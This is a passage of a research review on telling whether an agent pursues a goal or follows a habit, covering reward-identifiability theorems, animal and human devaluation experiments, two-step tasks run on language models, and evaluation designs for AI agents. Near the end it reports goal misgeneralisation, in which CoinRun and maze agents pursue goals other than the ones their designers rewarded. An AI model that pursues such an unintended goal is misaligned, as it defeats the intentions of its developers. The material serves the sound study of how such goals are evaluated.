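| Ignores the reward | Zero, or anything else | The robot turns towards the charger by a fixed rule |
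| Picks whatever earns most immediately | 1 for turning towards the charger | The robot likes the turn itself |

The habit hypothesis corresponds to the planner that ignores the reward. Because this planner is compatible with every reward function, no behaviour can rule any of them out. This is a problem for anyone who wants to act on the system's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy a helper follows, there is some possible reward function under which her loss would be at least half the worst possible loss.

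Moving the charger exposes a robot that always turns left, but it can't expose the planner in the table, which has a response for every situation, including moved chargers and blocked corridors. If the robot ignores the charger when its battery is full, the table contains that exception too. Experiments are still useful despite the theorem, because the habits an evaluator worries about are much simpler than the whole policy and fail in some situations. She can never rule out a "habit" as elaborate as the behaviour itself, but it is hardly a habit if its responses change whenever the value of the outcome does.

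### Why simplicity does not settle it

An obvious response is to prefer the simplest pair of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

In their argument, applying the planner to the reward produces the policy with only a short extra instruction, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But the observer can also construct some pairs from the policy with a few instructions, so these are about as simple as any pair can be. She can use a planner that ignores the reward and returns the policy, or she can reward exactly the policy's own actions and have the planner pick whatever earns the most immediate reward. She can also reverse any sensible pair by putting a minus sign on both the planner and the reward, which adds very little complexity. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a robot that seeks its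 charger from one that tries to avoid it and gets every choice wrong.

For the remaining step, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the policy, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their evidence for the conjecture includes findings that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that individuals change their minds about what is rational.

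They also considered other ways to measure simplicity. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because a planner that ignores the reward takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help either, because each of the unwanted pairs has one trivial part. Requiring both parts to be equally complex also fails, because the observer can combine different unwanted pairs in different situations.

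The conjecture is less convincing for some machines. Listing a chess program's moves in every position would take an enormous table, but a search procedure and a rule for scoring positions generate them all. The shortest program for such a policy may therefore already consist of a planner and a reward, so the sensible pair would be about as simple as the policy. At best, though, the sensible pair would then tie with the unwanted pairs, which are never much more complex than the policy. The planner that "ignores the reward" would also contain the same search procedure, like the devices with a built-in planner that Orseau and colleagues had to deal with, so calling its behaviour a habit would just be a choice of label.

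### What could break the tie

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, compares such pairs to two physical theories that make identical predictions, so evidence never changes their relative probability. This is harmless in physics, because either theory can be used to make predictions. With goals, the difference matters once somebody changes the planner. If developers improve the robot's planning, it will reach the charger faster if it wanted the charger all along, but it will flee if it hated the charger and always chose wrongly.

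Choosing between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well requires assumptions that don't come from the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Assuming noisy-rational choice with a positive β is enough to exclude the robot that gets every choice wrong. But they note that people also make systematic mistakes, which anyone using such a model would misread as preferences. They consider it promising to start with a noisily rational planner and adjust it to fit the system's errors.

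People seem to have assumptions of this kind. They constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. The theorem applies to these judgments too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. An evaluator can adopt these assumptions, but they presumably work better for judging people than for judging neural networks.

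The evaluator can also use what she knows about how a system was trained. If the developers rewarded it for reaching the charger, it is unlikely to be a system that wants to avoid the charger but plans in exactly the wrong way, because those two errors would have had to cancel exactly. But she still can't tell whether the system wants the charger or follows a rule that worked equally well in training. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar shortcut for people, treating human biases as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced. They object that this assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which is "certainly not the case". A trained system's goal may likewise differ from its training reward.

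Looking inside the system could also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely hand would beat, but Bob has been playing confidently. She calls. She may want the money and be judging her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Armstrong and Mindermann write each version of Alice as a program of a few lines. Anyone who read the program could tell which version she was, provided that its variable names meant what they appeared to mean. A neural network has no such names, so a researcher has to work out what its internal activity represents.

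### A known goal and an unpredictable agent

Suppose the observer knows the system's goal and knows that the system pursues it competently. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that she may still be unable to predict what the system will do in a changed environment, because she doesn't know what it believes about causes and effects.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to get the best average outcome. It has learned from its original patients exactly how often each treatment works at each of two blood pressure levels. It will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at the level that 40% of the original patients had. The table divides the patients into five equally common types, which nobody can observe directly, and shows which treatments work for each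 type under two models of the disease.

| Patient type | Original blood pressure | Works originally | Works with the second drug, model 1 | Works with the second drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same as with the drug | B | B | B |
| 2 | Same as with the drug | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| 3 | Different | B | Neither | A |
| 4 | Different | A | B | A |
| 5 | Different | Neither | B | A |
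| Success rate of A | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Success rate of B | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit the original results exactly, so the AI's past behaviour cannot show which one it has learned. It will prescribe B to the new patients if it has learned model 1, and A if it has learned model 2.

Bellot and colleagues use the term *preference gap* for how much better the AI expects one decision to be than another. Among patients who already had the new blood pressure, B works for one more type than A, which adds 0.2 to the gap in favour of B. The other 60% of patients might respond to the drug in any way, so they could add or subtract up to 0.6. In the worst case, the gap in favour of B is −0.4 and the gap in favour of A is −0.8. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other one has a worst-case gap above zero, so she can't rule out either.

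The same arithmetic shows when prediction becomes possible. If 90% of the original patients had already had the new blood pressure, the rest could shift the gap by no more than 0.1. Seeing the system act competently in several related environments also narrows the range. Weaker assumptions widen it, as Bellot and colleagues calculated for the medical AI:

| What the observer can assume | Worst-case gap in favour of B | Worst-case gap in favour of A |
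|---|---|---|
| The AI knows the original success rates exactly | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues a proxy that is at least 90% likely to be satisfied when the real outcome is good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The AI knows that something has changed, but not what | −1 | −1 |

A gap of −1 is the lowest possible, so in the last case the observer has learned nothing about what the AI will do.

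This result assumes that the system has a goal and limits what an evaluator can predict from that goal. It also makes tests of whether a system has a goal harder to interpret. If the AI keeps prescribing B after the change, that looks like a habit, but B is also the best choice under model 1. If it switches to A, that is the best choice under model 2. Bellot and colleagues conclude that researchers need to find out what model of the world a system has, as well as observe its behaviour.

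### An observer who chooses the environments

An observer can learn much more if she designs the environments herself. Amin and Singh point out that some of the ambiguity about an agent's rewards is only a matter of units. In their setting, adding the same amount to every reward or multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes what the agent does, so the observer doesn't need to detect it. They call this *representational unidentifiability*. *Experimental unidentifiability* means that two rewards differ in substance but lead to the same behaviour in the environments tested so far. The observer can remove it by testing the agent in other environments.

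In the ideal case, the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere. She starts by pairing up the situations. In each one, the agent can stay or move to the other in its pair, so its choice reveals which it prefers. The preferred situations go on to another round, as in a knockout tournament, until only the best is left. She finds the worst in the same way. Then, in every other situation, she offers a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to the best situation or the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. If it considers staying as good as a 70% chance of the best situation, staying is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because she can test all the situations at once, she needs only about 21 experiments to measure 100 of them to within 0.01.

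Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best of the many single-maze methods they tried was typically wrong by more than 5 about at least one square. They proved that when an observer can use several mazes, choosing the most informative one each time is close to the best possible strategy. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) develops the idea further, with the aim of generalising to new tasks.

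These results assume that the agent plans perfectly in every environment, understands each new one and always wants the same things. More environments therefore don't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since the four robots in their table behave identically everywhere. They also can't rule out the constant reward, because an agent that doesn't care about anything might happen to behave like one that does. Amin and Singh deal with this by accepting any answer an algorithm returns for such an agent.

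Their method is mainly for identifying a goal, but it could also expose a simple habit, a use they don't discuss. A robot might always take action 1, whatever that action does. If action 1 means "stay", the robot stays put in both situations of every pair, which would make them equally valuable. After enough pairings, only a reward that is the same in every situation fits. The observer would then have good evidence that the robot isn't competently pursuing any goal defined over those situations. As with MEG, she would have to exclude goals that consist of performing the actions themselves.

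### What general competence requires

Inverse reinforcement learning finds a goal from a policy and a model of the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with the policy and the goal and finds the model. It proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's choices alone.

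For example, the observer can ask the mouse on the ice to try going right 100 times, returning to the start after each attempt. She gives it two ways to succeed, which are to slip at most $r$ times or to slip more than $r$ times. She then varies $r$ and watches which one the mouse aims for. Since the mouse slips a quarter of the time, a perfectly competent mouse aims to slip more than $r$ times when $r$ is below 25, and at most $r$ times when $r$ is 25 or higher. She can therefore infer from the switching point that the probability of slipping is about 0.25.

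The theorem allows for agents that often fail. Suppose the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible for every goal with up to $n$ sub-goals. If $P$ is the true probability of some result of an action and $\hat P$ is the observer's estimate, then

$$|\hat P-P|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With a slipping probability of 0.25 and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.065 for goals with 101 sub-goals and at most 0.0065 for goals with 10,001. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

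Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal for every goal it must reach with its next action, while its choices reveal nothing useful about the probabilities of different outcomes. Roughly, such an agent has to pick the action most likely to work, but doesn't have to estimate how likely it is to work. It can therefore do without a model of the world, as can a system with well-trained responses to cues.

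The theorem doesn't show what goal a system would pursue if nobody gave it one, because the experimenter supplies the goals. The theorem therefore bears only indirectly on whether the system has a goal of its own. Richens and colleagues stress that their proof shows the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A huge table of responses that achieved the same goals would also contain the model. Still, a system that can achieve many long and varied goals can't be relying on a few simple cues, which rules out the kind of habit easiest for an evaluator to describe.

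This is compatible with what Bellot and colleagues found. The medical AI also had accurate probabilities for its original environment, but these were not enough to predict its choices once another drug changed how the patients' bodies worked. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to a new environment requires more causal knowledge than taking on a new goal in a familiar one. So an evaluator who has extracted a system's model of the test environment must still find out what the system believes would happen under conditions the test didn't include.

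## Experiments that separate habits from goals in animals, people and machines

An experimenter who can't find out what a system believes can still change something the system ought to care about and see how it responds. Psychologists have done this with animals since the early 1980s, and researchers have adapted their methods to people, neural networks and language models.

### Rats and worthless pellets

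The psychologists Adams and Dickinson developed the standard method, *outcome devaluation*. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then moves the rat to its home cage and makes the pellets worthless to it, either by letting it eat its fill or by pairing the pellets with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The rat then goes back to the lever, which no longer delivers anything. After moderate training, rats press less if they no longer want the pellets than if they still do. After extensive training, they keep pressing even when they no longer want the pellets, and psychologists call this a habit.

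Many researchers explain the difference by two ways of choosing. *Model-free control* relies on values stored from past reward, while *model-based control* predicts the consequences of each action at the moment of choice. A model-free rat could store a single number for pressing, $Q$, and adjust it after every press:

$$Q\leftarrow Q+\eta\,(r-Q)$$

Here $r$ is the reward the press brought and η sets the size of the adjustment. If a pellet is worth 1 and 80% of presses deliver one, $Q$ settles at about 0.8. Feeling ill in the home cage doesn't change $Q$, because the rat isn't pressing anything there. A model-based rat multiplies the 0.8 probability of a pellet by the pellet's new value of zero, so it has no reason to press.

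The difference shows only in a short test without reward. The test must be short because a model-free rat also slows down before long. With η at 0.1, ten presses that bring nothing reduce $Q$ from 0.8 to 0.28. The test must omit reward because a rat that received the devalued pellets could learn from them directly. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an acquired aversion to the pellets pressed as much as the control group while the lever gave nothing, but pressed less once the pellets returned and the rats could learn from them. This drop also confirms that the devaluation had worked, so the rats' earlier persistence wasn't due to still liking the food.

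*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a version of the devaluation experiment with two levers that deliver pellets of different flavours. The experimenter devalues one flavour and compares how often the rat presses each lever. A rat that is merely less hungry, or discouraged because no food is coming, should press both levers less, whereas a rat that knows which lever brings which flavour should prefer the lever whose flavour was not devalued.

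Long training doesn't guarantee a habit. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less if they had just drunk some. This may be partly because the alcohol they earned depended on how many presses they made. De Wit and colleagues note that such schedules leave animals more sensitive to devaluation than schedules that make rewards available after an interval of time. An evaluator therefore can't infer that a response has become a habit just from how often training rewarded it.

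*Contingency degradation* breaks the link between an action and its outcome without changing the outcome's value. Suppose that in any given second a press brings a pellet with probability 0.1 and not pressing brings nothing. The experimenter then adds free pellets so that the probability is 0.1 whether or not the rat presses. Pressing no longer gains anything, so a rat that keeps track of what its actions cause should stop. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes a harsher version, in which a response prevents the reward. In either version, a subject needs some experience of the new arrangement to discover it, and stored values can change in that time too, so a subject that eventually stops may have been model-free all along.

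### Passing the test without planning

A system can also pass a devaluation test without planning. One way is to use a *successor representation*, which stores predictions of where the system will end up instead of how much reward it will get. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, define it as the expected number of future visits to each situation, with later visits discounted. If $M(a,s)$ is that number for situation $s$ after action $a$, and $R(s)$ is the reward there, the value of the action is

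$$Q(a)=\sum_s M(a,s)\,R(s)$$

The robot at the corridor junction has stored the prediction that a left turn leads to the charger. When its battery is full, the reward for reaching the charger drops to zero, and the value of turning left drops with it. The robot then stops going there, without having to simulate the route.

Now suppose builders reroute the corridors overnight so that the left branch leads to the empty room and the right branch to the charger, and the robot can see the new layout. A robot that plans turns right at once. The robot with stored predictions still turns left, because its predictions still reflect the old layout. *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction, describing a successor representation as quick to respond when rewards change but slow when the consequences of actions change. The table gives the behaviour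 expected before the system has had a chance to learn from new results.

| What has changed | Stored action values | Stored predictions of where actions lead | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome is now worthless | Carries on | Stops | Stops |
| The actions now lead elsewhere | Carries on | Carries on | Changes course |

The robot with stored predictions chooses actions for their expected outcomes, so the goal hypothesis fits it. But it lacks the flexibility of William James's Romeo. An evaluator who wants to know whether a system will get round a blocked route has to test that separately, because a system can be sensitive to an outcome's value without being able to find another route.

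### Five failures in people

Repeating the rat experiments with people was hard. Before 2018 only one study, by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009, had found that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. Its 31 participants pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack, for either one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the same effect in five experiments, two of which were close replications of Tricomi's.

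| Task | People | Brief training | Extended training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per cue | 48 or 96 trials per cue |
| Press a key for points | 43 | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue |
| Press a key for snacks (New York) | 64 | 2 sessions | 12 sessions |
| Press a key for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | 16 blocks | 96 blocks |

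In the shock experiment, for example, a white square on the left of the screen warned of a shock to the left wrist, which participants could prevent by pressing the left pedal in time. After training, the researchers disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the participants. Responses to that side's warning fell by an average of 74 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the other side. People with more training did not persist reliably more than those with less in any of the five experiments.

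These five failures are weaker evidence against an effect of training than their number might suggest. The Bayes factors against an effect were about 4 in the points experiment and the New York snack experiment, so each result would make an undecided observer only 80% confident that there was no effect. The Bayes factor was 1.8 in the shock experiment and close to 1 in the noise experiment. When De Wit and colleagues compared groups, they had at least 24 people in each. That was enough to detect an effect about half the size of Tricomi's most of the time, but they could have missed a small effect.

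Other researchers have also failed to replicate Tricomi's result, and they disagree about why. According to *The evaluation of devaluation*, two of the teams suggested that even the brief training had made most participants' habits as strong as they could be, so more training couldn't strengthen them. *The evaluation of devaluation* proposes instead that many of these apparent habits come from poor devaluation, since someone who still wants another crisp has a good reason to press the key. Experimenters can't make people eat until they are sick of a food, and some participants may be embarrassed to overeat or unsure what the task is for.

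More recent work has had some success in inducing habits in people. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, people trained on a phone game in their everyday lives, and longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. The most engaged players were more likely to stay goal-directed, although they had practised more and earned more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responding after a single session of about an hour, but its first version had to exclude roughly half the participants, and nobody has yet compared its results with those of other habit tasks. People can evidently form habits in an experiment, but it remains unclear which features of the training produce them. Identifying those features is also the least certain step in applying the method to machines.

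### Strong habits or poor knowledge

Even a clear failure to respond to devaluation has two possible causes. The cue may trigger the response so strongly that it overrides what the person wants, or the person may not know which response earns which outcome. This distinction matters in research on obsessive-compulsive disorder, because many patients repeat actions they would rather stop.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) summarises a 2011 experiment by Gillan and colleagues. Patients learned the rewarded responses as well as healthy participants did. After the experimenters said that some outcomes were now worthless, patients kept responding for those outcomes more often than healthy participants did. But the patients also knew less about which response had earned which outcome, so they might have persisted because of that gap rather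 than an unusually strong habit.

A later study of shock avoidance by Gillan and colleagues is better evidence for strong habits. Patients did as well as healthy people after three trials with each warning, but after another 30 they made more unnecessary responses once the shock was gone. If the patients had only had weak goal-directed control, the difference might have been there from the start. De Wit and colleagues still favour weak goal-directed control as the explanation, because their own experiments suggest that these tasks don't build habits in proportion to practice. Their reasoning is indirect, because they tested healthy students, who may form habits more slowly than patients do, and both explanations remain open.

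An evaluator faces the same uncertainty with a machine. A robot that keeps turning left towards its charger when its battery is full may lack information about where the turn leads or about the battery's charge. If a goal-pursuing robot has an independent 80% chance of having each piece of information, it lacks at least one in 36% of cases, so the Bayes factor for habit can't exceed 1/0.36, or about 2.8, however many left turns the evaluator sees. If she first makes 99% sure that the robot has each piece, the limit rises to about 50.

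De Wit and colleagues checked both kinds of knowledge in their avoidance experiments. All participants could report which warning went with which response and outcome, and most were confident that the disconnected side was safe. An evaluator can ask a language model similar questions, but she also has to consider whether its answers reflect the information it uses when it acts.

### The two-step task

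Devaluation gives only a few informative choices per subject, because an outcome can lose its value only once. The *two-step task*, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, tests for planning on every round. At the first step, a participant chooses between actions A and B. Action A usually leads to situation *a* and action B to situation *b*, but on 30% of rounds the actions lead the other way. In either situation, the participant then chooses between two options that may give a reward. The reward probabilities drift slowly between 0.25 and 0.75, so participants have to keep learning.

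Rounds with a rare transition help distinguish model-free from model-based control. Suppose someone chooses A, lands unexpectedly in *b* and gets a reward. A person using model-free control tends to choose A again because it was followed by a reward. Model-based control makes a switch to B more likely, because the reward raises the value of *b* and B leads there more often. If the value of *b* rises by 0.1, the value of B rises by 0.07 and the value of A by only 0.03.

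| Last round | Tendency under model-free control | Tendency under model-based control |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeat the first choice | Repeat |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

People's choices usually look like a mixture of the two columns. Researchers have often taken this as evidence that two systems, one for habits and one for goals, share control of behaviour.

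One weakness of the task is that planning barely increases reward. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the best model-based agent earned a reward on 55.7% of rounds and the best simple model-free agent on 55.8%, while random choices at both steps earned one on 50%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports simulations in which planning brought no advantage in this task. A participant who doesn't plan may therefore be able to plan but have no reason to make the effort.

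### Habits that imitate planning

Akam and colleagues examined a simpler version in which planning does earn more reward. Common transitions happen 80% of the time, and there is no choice at the second step. One situation gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities swap from time to time. The model-based agent now earned a reward on 64.9% of rounds, against 59.4% for the simple model-free agent. But the model-free agent also began to show the pattern in the right-hand column of the table, even though its learning rule ignored transitions.

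This happens because the events in a trial are correlated with whether the agent chose the correct first action, meaning the one that usually leads to the better situation. The correct action produces a reward after a common transition with probability 0.64 and no reward after a rare one with probability 0.16, a total of 0.80. For the other action, the total is only 0.20. Either combination therefore suggests that the agent chose correctly, which is more likely when it already strongly prefers the correct action. It then repeats its choice because of that preference, not because it took account of the transition. Akam and colleagues could remove this illusion by including in the analysis whether each choice had been correct. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) likewise warned, in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, that small changes to the design can make purely model-free agents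 look model-based.

No such correction removes the next problem. Akam and colleagues also simulated an agent that uses the place of the last reward as a cue. It learns four fixed responses:

- After a reward in *a*, choose A.
- After a reward in *b*, choose B.
- After no reward in *a*, choose B.
- After no reward in *b*, choose A.

This agent doesn't predict anything when it chooses, and its responses stay the same when the better situation changes. Yet its choices match every entry in the model-based column, even after the correction, and it earned more than the simple model-free agents. Distinguishing it from a model-based agent requires a longer record, because it responds only to the last round, while a model-based agent also responds to earlier rounds, with gradually less weight on older ones.

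A slightly cleverer agent also passes that test. It uses Bayes' rule to estimate which situation is currently better, then follows a fixed rule of choosing A for one estimate and B for the other. It earned about as much as the model-based agent, and its choices looked almost the same over many rounds. Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by checking which model gave the recorded choices a higher likelihood, but only because they had included this particular habit among the models they compared.

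To test for such a habit in a person, an experimenter could announce that A and B have swapped destinations. Someone who plans should adjust on the next choice, while someone relying on the four responses should at first choose wrongly. This combines the two-step task with the test that changes where actions lead.

People can also look as if they are not planning when they are. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020) found that participants' choices became mainly model-based when they received more detailed instructions, with little or no sign of simple model-free control. The instructions, described in the same researchers' earlier poster *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018), explained the rare transitions with a story, about magic carpets in one version and spaceships in another. Without such a story, some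 participants may plan with a mistaken idea of how the task works, and their choices can then look like a blend of planning and habit. Similarly, Bellot and colleagues could not predict the medical AI's choices without knowing its beliefs about causes.

Researchers also don't know whether the two-step task and devaluation measure the same thing. In an exploratory analysis from the phone-game study, model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour after devaluation, while model-based learning was associated with neither goal-directed nor habitual behaviour. If that result holds up, researchers can't treat a model-free score as a measure of habit.

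### A network and some language models

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, trained a small recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next, on a version of the two-step task. They used a model-free method over many episodes of ten rounds. At the start of each episode, they randomly gave one second-step situation a 0.9 probability of reward and the other a 0.1 probability. The network received its last action and reward as inputs. After training, they froze its weights, so it could adapt only through changes in its internal activity.

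The frozen network's choices matched the model-based pattern. Wang and colleagues concluded that model-free training can produce behaviour that researchers would normally interpret as model-based. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the training method which kind of control a network will use.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Akam's work allows other interpretations. Their version of the task is unusually favourable to the four fixed responses, because an agent that looks only at the last round's outcome would correctly identify the better situation 90% of the time. The transition probabilities also never changed during training, so the network could have learned a direct rule from rewards to actions. Swapping the transitions afterwards wouldn't show whether the network plans, because a network that plans with a model stored in its weights might go on using the old model. In such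 cases researchers have to look inside the network, as they have done with one that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

Language models can take the task as text. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, told GPT-3 that it could take a spaceship to planet X or planet Y and trade with aliens for treasure. The spaceship went to the other planet 30% of the time, which was the rare transition. Over 200 runs of 20 rounds, after a rare transition, GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its choice if it had found treasure and more likely to if it had found junk. Binz and Schulz took this to suggest that GPT-3 used a deliberate, model-based approach.

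A simpler explanation fits the results equally well. Each first-step action includes the name of the planet it usually leads to. A model can therefore make the apparently model-based choice by following the four fixed responses in words, naming the same planet again after treasure and the other planet after junk. GPT-3 also failed a test of causal reasoning, giving identical answers whether the experimenters told it that A caused B or that B caused A. This failure makes it less likely that GPT-3 was working out the consequences of its actions in the two-step task.

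*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) ran the task on 35 language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and versions of LLaMA-2. Models with more parameters made more model-based choices, and GPT-4 scored well above the human level. The size of the training dataset made no clear difference. Asking five of the models to break the problem into steps first raised their model-based scores by 65% on average, and asking them to step back and identify the relevant principles first raised the scores by 119%.

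These models are several generations old, but the effect of the prompts still matters for using the test. Changing the wording more than doubled the score without altering the model's weights, much as a better story made human participants look like planners. A low score may therefore mean only that the model did not reason about the task on that occasion. A high score is hard to interpret until researchers rule out the fixed responses, for instance by giving the actions neutral names and changing where they lead partway through.

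### A devaluation experiment for language-model agents

In November 2026, Schulz and Scheuber published a design for a devaluation experiment on an agent built on a language model, which they had not yet run. They wanted to find out when a machine can serve as a model of a human disorder, and they used compulsive behaviour as a worked example. Most of the design would also suit an evaluator who wants to separate goals from habits.

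The experimenters use rewards to train two identical copies of an agent to give particular responses to particular cues. One copy gets brief training and the other gets much more. They then devalue an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing the change or by telling the copies that the outcome is now worthless. Neither copy receives feedback in the final test, for the same reason that the rat's lever delivers no pellets. If a copy keeps responding for the worthless outcome, three further results should show why.

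| Test | If control by goals is weak | If habit is too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief and extended training | Persists about equally after both | Persists only after extended training |
| Ask which response earns which outcome | Knows little | Knows well |
| Silence the pathway from cue to response | Still persists | Stops |

Identical copies are an advantage over animal experiments, since any two rats differ in more than their training. Schulz used such copies in a related experiment on a small language model. The two copies in each pair carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. This resembles contingency degradation, except that the other copy's link between action and reward was broken from the start. In all sixteen pairs, the copy whose rewards depended on its actions went on to learn a new task faster,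 so the link had affected more than the behaviour that earned the reward.

Unlike a rat, a language model can also produce such results by imitating its training data, which contains accounts of habits, including overtrained animals that keep working for food they no longer want. If the model recognises the situation, it may behave as those accounts suggest. It could then persist after long training without having formed a habit, or stop after devaluation because a sensible character would stop.

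Schulz and Scheuber propose a control called a *told copy*, which is the same model without the extra training. It reads the training examples or a description of the training history, then takes the same test. If it also keeps responding for the worthless outcome, reading about the training was enough to produce the persistence, and researchers can't attribute it to a habit that the training created. If the told copy stops and the trained copy carries on, the training had an effect that reading about it did not.

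The second conclusion holds only if the told copy can use such a description, so the experimenters have to check this on another task first. Even then, a history may affect the model differently when it is given in the input than when it is built into the weights. Schulz and Scheuber therefore consider a told copy weaker evidence than a second control, in which language models from other developers predict the result from the materials alone.

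Schulz and Scheuber tried the second control on an earlier study, in which GPT-4 had scored as more anxious on a questionnaire after reading about traumatic events and less anxious after a relaxation exercise. Three models from other developers predicted both the direction and the size of these changes for a person who had read the same texts. We therefore can't tell from GPT-4's scores whether it was in an anxiety-like state or was continuing a familiar kind of writing. None of the 43 published studies they reviewed had used either control.

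An evaluator may reasonably care less than a psychiatrist about where a response comes from, because an agent that keeps sending emails after they have stopped being useful is a nuisance whether it has a habit or is imitating a description of one. But the source affects when the behaviour will recur. A response that depends on recognising a famous experiment may never appear in ordinary work, while one that training attached to a common cue could appear every day. To tell them apart, the evaluator could repeat the test with unfamiliar cues and rewards in a setting that doesn't resemble a laboratory.

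Silencing avoids most of the problem with text, because the experimenters change the network and leave its input alone. Mugan and colleagues cite similar experiments in animals, in which disrupting the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, left the animals' actions sensitive to devaluation. But in a language model, nobody knows in advance which components form the pathway from cue to response, or whether habits and goals have separate components at all. Schulz and Scheuber concede that researchers can rarely separate the parts of current networks so cleanly. The experimenters would also have to check that silencing had not damaged the model generally, since a model that can no longer do anything properly will also stop responding for the worthless outcome.

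## Reinforcement-learning agents in unfamiliar environments

Networks that play small video games are easier to study than language models, because an experimenter can change the game and knows exactly what earned reward in training. They also provide the standard examples of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in an unfamiliar environment but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

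### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agents still ran and jumped competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

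Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared an agent trained in this way with a fixed rule that only ran or jumped to the right in the game *CoinRun*. When the coin was placed at random, the trained agent got it in 59.1% of levels and the fixed rule in 55.5%. In one level, the trained agent missed the coin, reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in view behind it. An agent trained with the researchers' own method went back for the coin in the same situation.

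So the coin was not the agent's goal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) reaches the same conclusion with a general test of whether a system changes its behavior when an outcome is guaranteed. An agent that runs to the end in order to get the coin should stop when the coin is right in front of it, but the CoinRun agent carried on to the end.

Langosco and colleagues applied the same test to "reach the end" by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. The researchers concluded that it was pursuing "move right" rather than "move to the wall". But the network's critic, the part that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, whether or not a coin was there, so an evaluator who relied on it would have named the wrong goal.

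The remaining explanations are that the agent has the goal of getting as far right as possible or the habit of running right. Both predict the same moves wherever the way to the right is open. A level where a barrier blocks the way and the only route around it starts to the left would distinguish them. If the agent can see the detour and is able to run left, it should turn back if it has the goal and jump against the barrier if it has the habit.

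Langosco and colleagues' maze agents come closer to passing such a test. In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When it was later placed elsewhere, the agents ignored it and went to the corner. Every maze was new, and a route through a maze usually includes turns away from its destination, so an agent with only a habit of going up and right would often get stuck. Reaching the corner therefore looks more like a goal for these agents than reaching the end of a level does for the CoinRun agents.

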